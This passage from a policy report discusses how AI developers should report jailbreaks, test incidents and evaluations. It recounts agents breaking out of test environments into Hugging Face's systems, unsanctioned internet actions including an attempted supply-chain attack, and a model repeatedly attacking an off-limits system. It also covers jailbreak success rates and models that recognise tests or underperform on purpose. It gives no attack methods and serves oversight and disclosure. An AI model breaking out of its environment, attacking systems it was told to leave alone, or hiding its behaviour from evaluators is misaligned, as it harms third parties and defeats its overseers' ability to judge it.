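OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because the flaws might not have been fixed. It also withheld the names of the software in a separate test, in which Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. This is reasonable, but unlike with a recipe for a nerve agent, which stays dangerous, there is less reason for secrecy once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates. Developers could therefore commit to adding the names and technical details to their reports after a fixed period, except for flaws that still haven't been fixed. Until then, they could publish the number and severity of the flaws and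 ask the software makers to confirm them.

### Should reports cover what happened during testing?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be solving test problems, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A report that gave only the agents' scores would have left out the break-in.

There was another case that month. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 attempts at two of its challenges. In the most serious incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. AISI believes the agents' attempts failed and did no real harm. OpenAI says two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

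Events like these affect how readers should interpret the scores, since a model that leaves the test environment may be looking for the answers. They are also evidence about how the model behaves when it has powerful tools and a difficult goal. State incident reporting would miss most of them because it generally covers only incidents in which someone dies or is injured.

Incidents can also lead to better tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added a realistic system that the model was not allowed to attack to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into that system in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In AISI's supply-chain test, by contrast, Astra misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models. A report that included only one of these tests would mislead readers about whether Astra stays within its instructions.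 OpenAI deserves credit for including both results in Astra's system card.

If a model goes outside the test environment, the report should say so, even if the developer keeps the full investigation separate. There are good reasons to keep it separate, because developers need time to investigate, a detailed account could help people escape from a test environment, and developers might monitor their tests less closely if they had to publish everything they found. The report could still state which model was involved, how many attempts went outside the test, whether they affected anyone, whether the developer told those people, and whether the published scores include those attempts. It should also describe how the developer monitored the tests, because a report of "no incidents" means little if nobody checked for them.

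This section of the report should cover an incident involving an earlier model if the incident changed how the developer tested or protected the new one. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, so a rule limited to tests of the new model would have left the incident out of Astra's report. Developers should also update reports when they discover something after release. OpenAI already does this for other corrections. It revised Astra's system card on three dates in the month after publication and listed the changes at the top.

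## What should a report say about known jailbreaks, and what should stay private?

A full description of a jailbreak would let people use it, so developers can't publish jailbreaks the way they publish test scores. But most of what readers need to know about a jailbreak wouldn't help an attacker. A developer can keep the method private and still report how long testers took to find the jailbreak, what it got the model to do, and whether it still works.

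### What developers can report without teaching the method

| What to publish | What readers learn from it | What to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard failed, such as the model's own training, a filter or the monitoring of accounts | Whether other protections still work | How the attack got past it |
| The areas affected, such as biology or cyber | Which dangers have increased | The harmful requests and answers |
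| Whether the jailbreak is universal, and the definition used | Whether an attacker needs one method or many | The method |
| The expert hours needed to find it, and the testers' skills and access | How much effort an attacker might need | Records of what the testers tried |
| The success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | How much persistence helps | The prompts |
| The severity, and the scale used to judge it | Whether the answers would help anyone do harm | The details of that harm |
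| Whether the developer has fixed it, and the result of a retest | Whether the danger continues | How the fix works |

An entry in a model report could read like this (the figures are invented):

> In March, three outside experts found a universal jailbreak for biology after a combined 40 hours of work. It succeeded on 82% of harmful requests on the first attempt and 97% within ten attempts. It got past the output filter, but our account monitoring detected it. We fixed it in April. The same experts then needed another 60 hours to find a variant, which we have not yet fixed.

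A customer or a regulator would learn a lot about the safeguards from this. An attacker would learn that a variant exists and that the output filter is the weak point, but not how to get past it. Even that is an *information hazard*, a risk that comes from spreading true information, so a developer could reasonably wait until it had fixed the variant before naming the filter.

### How the risk grows with repeated attempts

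The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A rate that looks low for one attempt can be high for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 99% within 500.

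After researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would probably succeed at least once.

Attempts often aren't independent. A filter that blocks a message once may block it every time, and some requests are much easier to get answered than others. An average of 1% is therefore compatible with very different risks:

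| How the 1% average arises | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at the same request |
|---|---|
| Every attempt at every request has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| One request in ten succeeds 10% of the time, and the rest never do | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, and the rest never do | 1% |
| Every attempt has a 1% chance, but each failure carries a 5% risk that the developer bans the account | 17% |

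In the last case, an attacker who could open three accounts would have a 42% chance of success. Attackers can also do better than 63% by learning from their failures. Readers can't work out from a formula which of these cases applies, so developers should measure and report the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

Causing serious harm usually takes more than one answer from a model. If a project required answers to 20 forbidden questions, and each took 100 attempts on average, the attacker would need about 2,000 attempts, nearly all of them failures that the developer could notice. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies compares such a jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model.

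### How hard are safeguards to break?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most useful measurements. Its experts pose as attackers and try to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that they had succeeded against every system they tested.

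AISI compared how long it took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes of expert time because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but seven hours is only one working day for an expert. The comparison covers only two systems, and AISI doesn't name them, so a customer can't use it to choose between products.

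Progress against biological misuse doesn't mean that a model's other safeguards are strong. Davies puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reported only the five hours would mislead readers about the model's other safeguards. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak either. In data from a public competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

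A figure for expert hours can also go out of date. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated the search for jailbreaks, the cost of computing matters more than the hours a person would need, so reports should give both.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measures cost in dollars. It built software that combines known types of jailbreak automatically, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using this software would spend to find one:

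| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release, which is relevant because an OpenAI model ranks near the top. Google DeepMind objected that jailbreaks differ in severity, so the results aren't a full assessment of Gemini's safety.

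The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the testing method matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. But according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Both results can be true because FAR.AI recombined known attacks, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones, and OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported before the model's release. AISI expected more testing to uncover similar attacks. A company that quoted only FAR.AI's result would make its safeguards look much stronger than the evidence as a whole suggests.

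OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip, or about a month on 1,000 chips. It also reproduces reported jailbreaks, reduces the risk from them and tests again. The computing time shows how much effort OpenAI made, but readers also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how many still work.

Bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, could provide another measure. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that one OpenAI safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities since July 2025, with a recent average payment of $250. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but few people may have taken part, or the rules may have been too strict. Six rewards are weak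 evidence about the safeguards without the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of rejected submissions.

The author also criticises a rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time. A jailbreak that works on one attempt in ten would fail that test, but someone who tried it 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

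### Who decides how severe a jailbreak is?

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of a jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS, 2026), Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access.

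Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns who said the jailbreak let Fable write proof-of-concept attacks, which defenders also use. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw the findings, said they involved prompts meant for defensive work. The government had lifted its controls by early July, and Anthropic restored access.

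The people involved could have agreed on what the model did and still disagreed about whether it justified a shutdown. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it covers, how easily the attacker could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

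A jailbreak's severity depends on what attackers could already do. Under the draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that found Log4Shell before anyone had disclosed it would have given attackers a huge advantage, but one that finds it today gives them nothing new, because scanners and existing models can find it too.

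This is sensible, but it brings back the problem of ratcheting. If the comparison includes other AI models, one company's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of another company's model look less severe, because an attacker could use the less protected model instead. Every company could then rate its own jailbreaks as minor while the combined danger grew. A report should therefore state the date of the comparison and whether it includes other AI models, and ideally give a second rating that leaves them out.

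### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker, who has a limited time to fix it before the finder publishes. Under this practice, called *coordinated disclosure*, the deadline gives the maker a reason to act, and publication lets everyone else learn from the flaw. When a flaw affects several companies, a body called CERT/CC can tell all of them and coordinate the fixes, as it has done since 1988.

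Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies should adopt a similar system. Both have found jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. AI companies could copy much of the system, but "report, fix, publish" depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw.

A programmer can often correct the lines of code that cause a software flaw, but a jailbreak rarely has such a clear cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that flaws in machine-learning models are harder to pinpoint because the models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic. A filter trained to catch the reported attack can still miss a variant. A broader filter would catch more variants but would probably also block more legitimate requests.

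Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given only a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. To find out whether a fix works, testers need to attack the repaired model again, so a report that calls a jailbreak "fixed" should give the result of that retest and any change in over-refusal.

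When to disclose a jailbreak also depends on how people get the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a jailbreak for everyone at once, whereas users of ordinary software often put off installing updates. With an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, the developer can't change the copies they already have. AISI adds that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off its other safeguards. A rule to keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed could therefore keep it secret forever. Developers of these models should do their most serious jailbreak testing before release, while they can still withhold the weights.

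A jailbreak found in one company's model may also work on other companies' models. If the first company fixes it and publishes the details, the others are exposed. A flaw in software that several companies use creates the same problem, and CERT/CC's solution is to tell them all before anyone publishes. A model report should therefore state whether the developer has warned other companies that might be affected.

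### How can outsiders report a jailbreak?

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Having an address for reporting jailbreaks doesn't guarantee a personal response. Rich Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, but it is a good reason for companies to publish how many reports they receive and how quickly they respond.

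OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving CBRN weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing "even resolved" jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 doesn't pay, but it gives researchers much better terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable shutdown. Another possible reason is that weapon instructions, unlike software flaws, stay dangerous after a fix. But that justifies permanent secrecy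 only about the prompts and answers, so a researcher could still say that they had found a serious jailbreak, when they reported it and how long the fix took.

Researchers also need legal protection. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak is admitting to a violation. A *safe harbour* would protect people who test in good faith and report what they find. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes and has a commercial interest, argues that without one, companies risk discouraging research that would make their systems safer. A safe harbour needs limits, since someone who planned to use a weapon recipe could also claim to be testing. It could require researchers to report promptly, keep harmful answers private and stop once they have enough evidence.

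The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) would provide a national reporting system but no safe harbour. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support a national database of AI flaws and help develop ways to rate them and norms for when to publish them. Reporting would be voluntary. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross compares the plan to the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST already runs for software.

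The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an AI system's safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. This is useful because people could report a jailbreak before a criminal used it, whereas the state laws require a report only after serious harm. But the definition would also cover a trick that makes a chatbot tell an offensive joke, so the database would need good severity ratings to be useful. NIST would have three years to report to Congress on its progress. A similar bill from 2024 never became law, according to Werner (2024), in *U.S. House Introduces AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The current bill faces the same January deadline as the other bills in Congress.

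Other proposals don't depend on Congress. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting the system for disclosing software flaws to machine-learning models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale, warn every affected company and set a deadline for publication. Researchers from several American universities took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC but still depends on developers choosing to respond.

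### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed rules for what to share and with whom. They cover tests related to biology, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
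|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, methods and analysis; elicitation techniques |
| 3 | The developer and a few others who need the information, sometimes including government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

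Jailbreaks belong in the third tier. Developers may share them more widely after fixing them or after a set time (the Forum's example is 12 months). They would tell only trusted networks that a model has an exploitable weakness, even if they didn't name the model.

The Forum is right to keep methods private, but this goes too far. AISI has told the public that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and FAR.AI has named the models that were easiest to break, both without publishing a working attack. The Forum worries about "attention hazards", meaning that publicity could give attackers ideas, and FAR.AI's ranking does point them towards Grok. But publishing the ranking probably helps the public more than it helps attackers, because anyone willing to spend $58 could have discovered Grok's weakness, while most customers and officials would never have run the test.

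The rules also conflict over public models. Developers are supposed to name the model they tested if it is already public, but nobody is supposed to publish the name of a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A public model with a jailbreak that serious falls under both rules, and this is when customers most need an answer.

The Forum would also keep more about elicitation private than STREAM, which says developers should describe their elicitation methods publicly. In a footnote, the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these details in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation, which would at least show whether the testers had tried hard.

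The developer usually decides which tier applies. Test results can move 8 of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list to a different tier. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level when a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for safety, because evidence of a real danger is more useful to attackers, but the public would get less evidence about a model that is dangerous than about one that is not.

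### Is the secrecy for safety or for reputation?

When a developer keeps a jailbreak private, outsiders can't tell whether the company wants to prevent attacks or avoid embarrassment, because a jailbreak that would help attackers would usually embarrass the developer too. They can instead examine the terms on which the developer keeps it private.

Secrecy for safety should normally end when the danger does. An agreement that permanently forbids a researcher to mention a jailbreak the company has already fixed is hard to justify on safety grounds. The best argument for one is that an old jailbreak might inspire a new one or still work on another company's model, but that justifies withholding only the prompts, not the date of the report or the severity of the problem. A fixed deadline for disclosure helps only if it is short enough. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor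 in September, so under a 12-month rule the public could learn about a jailbreak long after most users had moved to a newer model.

Selective disclosure is another warning sign. A company that published how long experts took to jailbreak its models when the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, but stopped when it fell to two hours, would be protecting its reputation. Developers can avoid this suspicion by committing before they test to publish the same facts whatever the result, and to delay publication only for reasons they have set out in advance.

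Someone outside the company should also check what it withholds, as with classified weapons results. A developer could give AISI or a similar body the full list of known jailbreaks when it releases a model. That body could then confirm in the model report how many were serious, how many still worked and whether the developer had a good reason to withhold each missing detail. The state laws' redaction rules don't include such a check.

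Publishing the number of known jailbreaks could make companies look worse for searching harder, so reports should also state how much effort went into finding them. A developer that reports 12 serious jailbreaks after 5,000 hours of expert testing may have stronger safeguards than one that reports none after 50 hours.

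## How good are published reports, and would a legal duty improve them?

Most developers could report their tests far better than they do. In 2025, even the most detailed reports met only about half of the criteria for a well-documented biology test, and some companies released important models with no report at all. A legal duty to report should prevent most of these omissions, but it will improve the quality of reports less unless the law specifies what they must contain and gives outsiders the means to check them.

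### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, assessed three reports against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

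STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives (a report describes either its human graders or its AI grader, for example), so about 23 apply to any one test. The table gives the best-documented test in each report:

| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology (part of LAB-Bench) | 11 of 23 |
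| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons knowledge | 5 of 19 |
| Best of all three, criterion by criterion | | 16 of 23 |

The last row shows how much developers could improve just by copying each other. Quality also varied within reports. OpenAI met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological risk.

Some of the missing details would have changed what readers concluded. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

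OpenAI used an easier version of the same virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI clearly explained a similar change for ProtocolQA, so it could have warned readers about this one too.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete description of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to plan. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed would have helped, with little risk of contaminating the test. Elicitation details are harder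 to publish because they might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give the full details to an independent body, which could then publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and the companies published these reports before it existed. The sample leaves out companies that published no report or too little to grade, so the scores reflect the industry's better reporting in 2025.

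### What the indexes measure

Two indexes cover more companies but look at test reports less closely. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about. These are the overall grades and the two areas closest to disclosure:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
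|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The risk assessment grade is more useful for judging reports than the information sharing grade, because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly the developer describes its elicitation, trials with people and testing by outsiders. The information sharing grade covers whether the company publishes its system prompts, but also whether it answered the Institute's own survey (five of the nine did) and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A developer with excellent test reports could lose marks for disagreeing with that statement.

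The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades. It had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little. An F for risk assessment could therefore mean that a company tested badly, or that it tested well but didn't report it.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators, scored several companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several of the indicators they kept. But some companies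 also disclosed less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

Only 10 of the 100 indicators concern risks and how developers mitigate them. The rest cover subjects such as training data, water use and who uses the model. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, is therefore weak evidence of how well it reports weapons tests. Cooperation with the researchers also affected the scores. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than companies such as Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to collect themselves.

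The index's findings on testing agree with those of Reed and colleagues. Companies usually published some results on risk but gave little detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't judge contamination.

### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card in April. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues graded came out on 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. A late report can still help researchers, but it arrives after customers have decided whether to use the model.

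California's SB 53 now requires a report by the day of release. If Grok 4 exceeded the law's computing threshold, publishing its report six weeks after release would now break the law. GPT-4.1 is harder to judge, because calling it "not a frontier model" would now be a legal claim about how much computing went into the model, and outsiders usually can't check that figure.

Reports have improved in some ways since 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the tools, number of attempts and human help in several cyber tests. Reed and colleagues found this kind of elicitation detail missing from biology tests. The card also includes AISI's unflattering finding about supply-chain attacks and lists later corrections. The Future of Life Institute now ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and range of outside testers.

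Other gaps remain. Anthropic still doesn't state what result would have put Claude Opus 5.5 in its higher category for chemical and biological weapons, which is one of the criteria that nobody met in 2025. xAI's tests omit whole subjects, such as the automation of AI research. Outside the weapons tests, Stanford HAI found that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

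### What can outsiders check?

A reader who can't run a test has to trust the developer or someone else who has examined the model. The value of an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's access, time and independence.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

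| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on new data and see some of its internal calculations | Substantial, such as the methods and error margins of the company's own tests | A large improvement in ability |
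| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal state | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

More access mainly reduces the chance of missing something. A model may refuse or fail every prompt an evaluator tries and still have a dangerous ability that a little retraining would bring out. Under this scheme, even METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol looks like black-box access to the model itself, although METR had a version without guardrails and could read its raw reasoning. "Full access" in a press release could mean any of the three levels, so a report should specify what the evaluators could do.

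The time evaluators get matters as much. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it already has but can rarely design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong. The developer's concern about delay is reasonable, and a model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluator ends up testing a different one. If developers reported the number of days and the version tested, readers could judge how serious either problem was.

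Deeper access also has drawbacks. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or details of how to get past a filter, and someone at the company has to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. That seems plausible for documents but less certain for the model itself, because some of the software for examining models securely is still too inefficient to use reliably at this scale.

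Independence is harder to measure. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for their work. One member, SecureBio, explains how it applies the standard to biology tests:

- It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient.
- It may accept money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses any funding.
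- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't make it remove unfavourable findings.

The last condition matters most. METR's agreement with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, let the company block some conclusions about risk.

SecureBio also keeps some of its questions private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it shares. A large gap would suggest that a developer had trained on the shared questions. SecureBio publishes its own report where it can, so that a company can't quote its findings selectively. These are good rules, but evaluators adopt them voluntarily, and a developer that dislikes them can hire someone else. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when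 one is appropriate.

Audits required by law would remove some of that choice. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress would add government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers. California has started by regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, and anyone who was responsible for the subject of an audit in the previous 12 months can't work on that audit. An executive order has since moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

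California's new AI laws don't require any AI company to have an audit, but any auditor a company hires must be registered. Companies have an incentive to be audited because it may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the sponsors, said that the industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but companies can still choose to assess themselves.

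### When a model recognises a test

A developer can run a test properly, report it accurately and still mislead readers if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

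Suppose a model would deceive its user in 5% of situations that it believes are real and never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1%. In ordinary use, where almost nothing is a test, the rate will be 5%. More generally, if *r* is the rate in situations the model thinks are real and *a* is the share of tests it recognises,

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

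A developer that knew *a* could correct the result by dividing 1% by 0.2, which gives the true rate of 5%. But developers usually estimate *a* from the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. If the reasoning revealed only half of the recognised tests, the developer would divide by 0.6 and report about 1.7%, a third of the true rate.

Apollo Research has already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, according to Charnock and colleagues. The problem also affects capability tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately do badly. Retraining the model on the task may reveal the hidden ability, which is one reason to give evaluators grey-box access.

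Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may attack a computer because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody will get hurt. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, so the 12% rate of malicious actions could overstate or understate the rate in real use.

Developers should report how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and give separate results for the attempts where it did and didn't. The comparison would be imperfect, because the most artificial scenarios may differ in other ways, but a large gap would be a clear warning. Evaluators with white-box access can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, or suppress those signs to see whether its behaviour changes.

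### What would a legal duty add?

One argument for a legal duty is that it could make reports easier to compare. All three companies that Reed and colleagues compared used a version of the same virology test, but only Google reported error margins, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores. A common format would have produced both. The state laws don't supply one, though, and a law that requires only "summaries" could produce reports harder to compare than those three.

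A legal duty could also stop companies from disclosing less when competition gets tougher. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when risks got too high, some because competitors might not do the same. Voluntary disclosure has the same weakness, because a company that publishes an alarming result may lose customers to one that publishes nothing. A law requiring both to publish would remove that disadvantage. In the transparency index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid looking bad but gain little from being much more open than their rivals.

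The strongest argument for a legal duty is probably that it would hold companies accountable for false statements. Without a specific law, it isn't always clear who could take a company to court for breaking its own safety policy. SB 53 makes that policy binding and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Could a duty backfire?

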